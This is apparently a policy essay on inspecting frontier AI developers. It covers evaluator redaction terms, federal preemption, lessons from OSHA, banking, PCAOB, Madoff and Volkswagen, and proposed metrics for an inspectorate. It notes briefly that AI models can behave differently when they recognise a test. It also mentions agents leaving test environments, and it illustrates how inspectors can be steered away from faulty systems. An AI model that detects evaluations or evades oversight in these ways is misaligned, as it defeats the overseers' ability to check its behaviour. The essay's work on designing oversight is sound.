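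The terms Anthropic then agreed with METR largely keep Amodei's promise. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies redaction by pointing out that some safety information could help malicious actors. But evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

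OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have become more open. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) records OpenAI's statement in July 2025 that it reported assessors' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which left the choice with OpenAI. In the pilot review of its monitoring system in summer 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood Research could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the November terms, OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may be unable to check it.

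A company that only wants to protect a secret should accept wording that keeps the finding and omits the secret. It should also ask for cuts to favourable passages when they reveal as much as unfavourable ones. A statute can list the permitted grounds for redaction and give the company about ten working days to invoke them, after which the inspectors may publish. The statute should also override private contracts, since Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

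### The case for one federal rulebook

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA represents technology companies in general, so its position is not necessarily that of any one frontier developer.

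About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption much less than he assumes, most of the saving disappears. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that total includes AI laws of every kind, and only a few states have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. His estimate of the saving is therefore of very little use for estimating what a state inspection law would cost.

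CCIA's campaign has had mixed results. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, SB 5, but he signed it. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House has been more sympathetic, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

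The concern about conflicting rules is fair, especially for inspection. If ten states each sent a team to examine the same model, the company would have to reveal its secrets to all ten and answer the same questions ten times. But someone who objects only to duplication should be willing to support a federal duty at least as strong as the state duties it would replace. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, although this is weak evidence that CCIA opposes it.

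Congress could address the concern by letting states rely on a federal inspector's report and barring them from repeating the same work. Developers' duties under state law should lapse only once federal inspections have begun. Otherwise a developer could be free of state rules for years while Congress or an agency delayed the federal ones.

### Support for binding oversight

Anthropic has published a draft federal law, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed tests that would become compulsory after a trial period. According to CNBC, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that he had met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to support its provision on independent verification organisations. That provision would probably bind OpenAI, so his support is more significant than a general call for regulation.

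According to CNBC, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills in September, apparently SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had endorsed both in August, and OpenAI did so on the day Newsom signed them. Anthropic took more political risk, because opponents could still have tried to stop the bills when it endorsed them. Neither company gave up much, since the bills as first drafted did not require developers to admit inspectors.

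Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement, but that without one, California could help to "establish the rules of the road." A company might support the FRONTIER Act for its verifiers or for its ban on new state rules. A company that supports it for the verifiers should also be willing to support Trahan's revised version, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

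## How to tell whether inspection works

A legislature that passes an inspection law will want to know after a few years whether to strengthen or repeal it. The data needed to answer that for AI isn't available yet, so the best evidence comes from studies of factories, banks and accounting firms that compare inspected companies with similar uninspected ones.

### Workplaces picked by lottery

Safety inspectors in California visit some firms in dangerous industries at random, so researchers can measure the effect of inspections almost as in a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not visited. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% on average and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found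 no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or survival.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Levine (2012) was more confident when he testified to Congress, saying the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

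The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal lottery, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) among workplaces with unusually high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of selection and the next three years. Each inspection that took place prevented about 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, therefore calls the evidence highly suggestive but not yet strong.

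*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the published paper by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), reports a bigger effect for the same programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. The longer period probably explains part of the gap. Another part may be that inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which makes the two groups look more alike unless the researchers adjust for it.

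Workplace inspections probably prevent injuries, but estimates of how many differ threefold, even with data on 13,000 workplaces and a lottery to choose which were inspected. An AI inspection regime would be harder to evaluate because there would be perhaps five developers and no lottery.

### Extra visits in Gujarat

More inspections do not always achieve much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment by the researchers who tested pollution auditors in Gujarat. They worked with the state regulator to double the rate of its own inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, and the regulator assigned the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

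The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. When the regulator chose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues modelled its choices and estimated that inspections it targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurement would have helped it further.

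Consistent with this, Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect. An AI inspectorate with five developers to watch can visit them all, so it mostly has to choose where to look inside each company. Inspectors who know about a company's earlier near misses should be able to pick more useful logs and test environments than they would by selecting at random. But their choices depend on what they have been told, much of it by the company.

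### Banks and auditors

Supervisors do not decide at random how much attention each bank gets, so *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses a substitute for random assignment. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into districts, and its staff spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank can therefore get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere because the other banks in its district are smaller. The paper matches such banks and finds that those with more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, being the largest bank in a district may bring other advantages, and matching can't rule these out as the cause.

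This is the most encouraging evidence for Wills's proposal to supervise AI developers as governments supervise banks. It is even relevant to severe events, because banks fail during downturns. But banks produce figures on bad loans every quarter, so researchers can see risk building up years before a collapse, and AI developers have no agreed equivalent of those figures.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett compared companies for which this oversight began at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that they found the figures more believable. Their reactions can't show whether the figures were actually more reliable.

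*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares audits by foreign auditors whom American inspectors could examine with audits by those whose governments forbade it. The auditors open to inspection did better audits, whether or not their country had its own audit regulator. Countries that refuse access may differ in other ways, so this association doesn't prove that inspection improved the audits.

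A power to inspect may also achieve less if officials never use it. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries and found that an auditor's first inspection improved its work beyond the effect of knowing that it could be inspected. This finding is relevant to the European Commission, which can examine AI models but does not appear to have done so.

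### Why a quiet decade proves little

All of these studies measured things that happen often. Workers get hurt and plants release smoke every week, so researchers can compare rates. The harms that most worry supporters of AI inspection may never have happened.

In a hypothetical example, five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and inspection halves that chance. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster would be 61% without inspection and 78% with it. Because a decade without a disaster is the most likely outcome either way, it would be very weak evidence that inspection had worked, and one disaster would also be weak evidence that it had failed.

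Officials therefore have to count something more common, such as agents that leave their test environments or alerts that nobody follows up. These are reasonable measures, but fewer small failures do not necessarily mean a lower risk of a large one. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its American refineries were running safely. Workers' trips and cuts have different causes from refinery explosions, and an agent's minor misbehaviour may likewise have different causes from a catastrophic loss of control.

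### Madoff and the trades nobody checked

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to invest his clients' money in shares and options. He confessed in December 2008. By then the SEC, the American securities regulator, had received six substantive complaints about him over 16 years, according to its inspector general's testimony to the Senate (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One of them, submitted in 2005, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

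The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's advisory business. Staff caught him in contradictions, then accepted his explanations. They never checked his trades with an independent party, which would have exposed him. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares for brokers, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later case, examiners drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.

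Even when outsiders replied, nobody followed up. Madoff had said that Barclays handled trades for him in London. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the bank wrote in May 2005 that his account showed no recent activity. It also mentioned a relationship with its British affiliate, but the examiners did not contact the affiliate. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that in January 2005 a client fund's statement showed $2.5 billion in large American shares, while the depository's records put Madoff's holding at less than $18 million. After the scheme collapsed, SEC staff confirmed the fraud within a few days with a phone call to the depository.

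The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that financial or other improper connections influenced any examiner's work. The teams were inexperienced, and they looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its clients' orders. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it until he told one of them. Independence, a major focus of the debate about AI evaluators, would not have fixed any of these problems.

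The examinations also did harm. When investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had looked at his firm. Kotz concluded that this gave him credibility and encouraged more people to invest. Several private firms with no power to compel anything had studied the same warning signs and stayed away. The *false assurance* created by a weak inspection can make it worse than no inspection. An AI statute could reduce this danger by forbidding a developer to advertise an inspection without stating what the inspectors did not examine.

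Where possible, an AI inspector should get evidence from someone other than the developer, such as a victim's server logs or a cloud provider's bills for computing power.

### Volkswagen and the test that cars could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests in the United States for years. Each test ran a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and turned the pollution controls up to full strength. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

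The test equipment worked, and the cars were clean while they were on the rollers. Regulators wrongly assumed that a car would behave the same way on the road, and they did not routinely check. A non-profit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. They reported in 2014 that both of the Volkswagens they tested far exceeded the emissions limit.

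Volkswagen blamed the excess pollution on technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulators tested the repaired cars, found that they still polluted too much, and changed the laboratory tests until the cars' software could no longer detect that it was being tested. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

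AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Independent checking, the remedy for Madoff's fraud, would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen's. An independent laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same clean result, however honest its staff, so it would also have needed to use a different test.

### What counting leaves out

An inspectorate can easily publish how many inspections it made and how many violations it found, but a high inspection count doesn't show that inspection works. The SEC could have counted five completed cases on Madoff, none of which uncovered his fraud. Gujarat's regulator could have reported twice as many visits to the plants in the experiment, even though the extra visits had little effect on pollution.

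Counts of violations are harder to interpret. They rise if companies behave worse, but also if inspectors become more skilful or choose better targets. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* points out that the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, does not choose the audits it inspects at random, so the faults it finds may not be typical, and correcting them may do little to improve a firm's other audits.

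Choosing targets from companies' own reports can make this worse. A post from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that when OSHA targets workplaces by injury rates alone, it visits many firms that comply fully and misses dangerous ones, including some whose rates are low only because they report inaccurately. If an AI inspectorate chose targets by reported incidents, the developers with the best monitoring would look the worst in its figures.

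### Measures a legislature could require

A statute could require the five measures below for each developer every year. All are proposals, and the last column shows why none is enough alone.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that inspectors found first | Share of serious problems that inspectors found before the company reported them | The company may confess just before inspectors reach a problem |
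| Time from request to access | Typical and longest waits, including requests still open | The company may quickly hand over something incomplete |
| Requests refused | Share refused, narrowed or withdrawn under pressure | Inspectors may stop asking |
| Findings fixed | Share of fixes that passed a new test, with serious faults shown separately | Inspectors may record only faults that are easy to fix |
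| Planted and repeated checks | Share of planted faults found; faults a second team finds in a random sample | Someone may warn the inspectors or the company |

The first measure should also record problems that outsiders found before either the company or the inspectors. The July attack, which Hugging Face discovered, would count as a failure for both. If inspectors are first to find only a small share of problems, that is a good sign when the company reports nearly all the others itself, but a bad sign when outsiders keep finding them.

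Madoff usually gave some kind of answer, so refusals would have revealed little about him. The statute should therefore also require inspectors to confirm a sample of important claims with a third party and publish how many they confirmed. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended much the same after the scandal, and the SEC's examination office agreed to all 37 of its recommendations.

Another recommendation was to assess every tip within 30 days of receiving it and begin any examination within 60. These limits are easy to measure but too long for AI. An inspectorate that received a tip at the first signs of trouble at OpenAI could have met the 60-day limit and still arrived after the attack on Hugging Face. A limit of five working days for assessing a tip about a model in use would be more sensible.

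A separate public body, such as a national audit office, could test inspectors by planting a harmless fault in a company's systems and seeing whether the inspectors find it. For example, it might create an agent account with more permissions than the company's rules allow. A few people at the company would have to know about the fault so that nobody mistook it for a real attack, and the audit office would need a sealed record of it. Having a second team repeat the inspection takes less cooperation, but that team should vary the conditions so that a trick that fooled the first team does not automatically fool the second.

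The audit office, rather than the inspectorate, should publish the results, because an inspectorate has an interest in a good score. It should give counts as well as percentages. If inspectors make four serious findings at a company and it fixes three, reporting only "75%" makes the evidence look firmer than it is.

### When findings fall by half

Suppose a developer has 400 systems that run AI agents, 200 for customers and 200 for internal tests. One in ten customer systems has a serious fault, as do three in ten internal ones. In the first year, inspectors examine 50 of each kind and find every fault in them, 20 in all. In the second year, they again examine 100 systems but find only 10 faults.

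One explanation is that the company became safer and its fault rate halved everywhere. The other is that nothing improved, but helpful staff steered the inspectors towards customer systems, perhaps by having the logs for those systems ready and describing the internal logs as out of date. The second team in the table, whose figures are averages, examines 100 systems drawn at random from all 400, before the company has repaired anything from that year's inspection.

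| Invented example | Year one | Year two: safer company | Year two: inspectors steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer systems inspected | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Internal systems inspected | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Faults found by inspectors | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Requests refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Findings fixed | All | All | All |
| Faults found by a second team | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Only the second team's result separates the two explanations. Both versions of the second year have the same number of inspections and the same number of findings. The company never refused anything, so counting refusals doesn't help either. Access might even be quicker when staff are steering the inspectors, since they have prepared the logs they want inspectors to read.

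The sample has to be fairly large. With a sample of 20 systems, the second team would expect two faults at the safer company and four at the other, which is too close to tell them apart. With a larger sample, the audit office could treat 15 or more faults as evidence of steering and be wrong only about one time in 20 in either case. The list from which the sample is drawn also has to be complete, since a company that left off its worst systems would have steered both teams.

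A third possibility is that the inspectors got worse. If experienced staff left and their replacements missed half of the faults, findings would again drop to 10, and a second team with the same training would miss the same faults. Faults planted in the systems being examined would reveal the decline, because an inspection team that found all 20 in the first year would find about 10 of 20 in the second.
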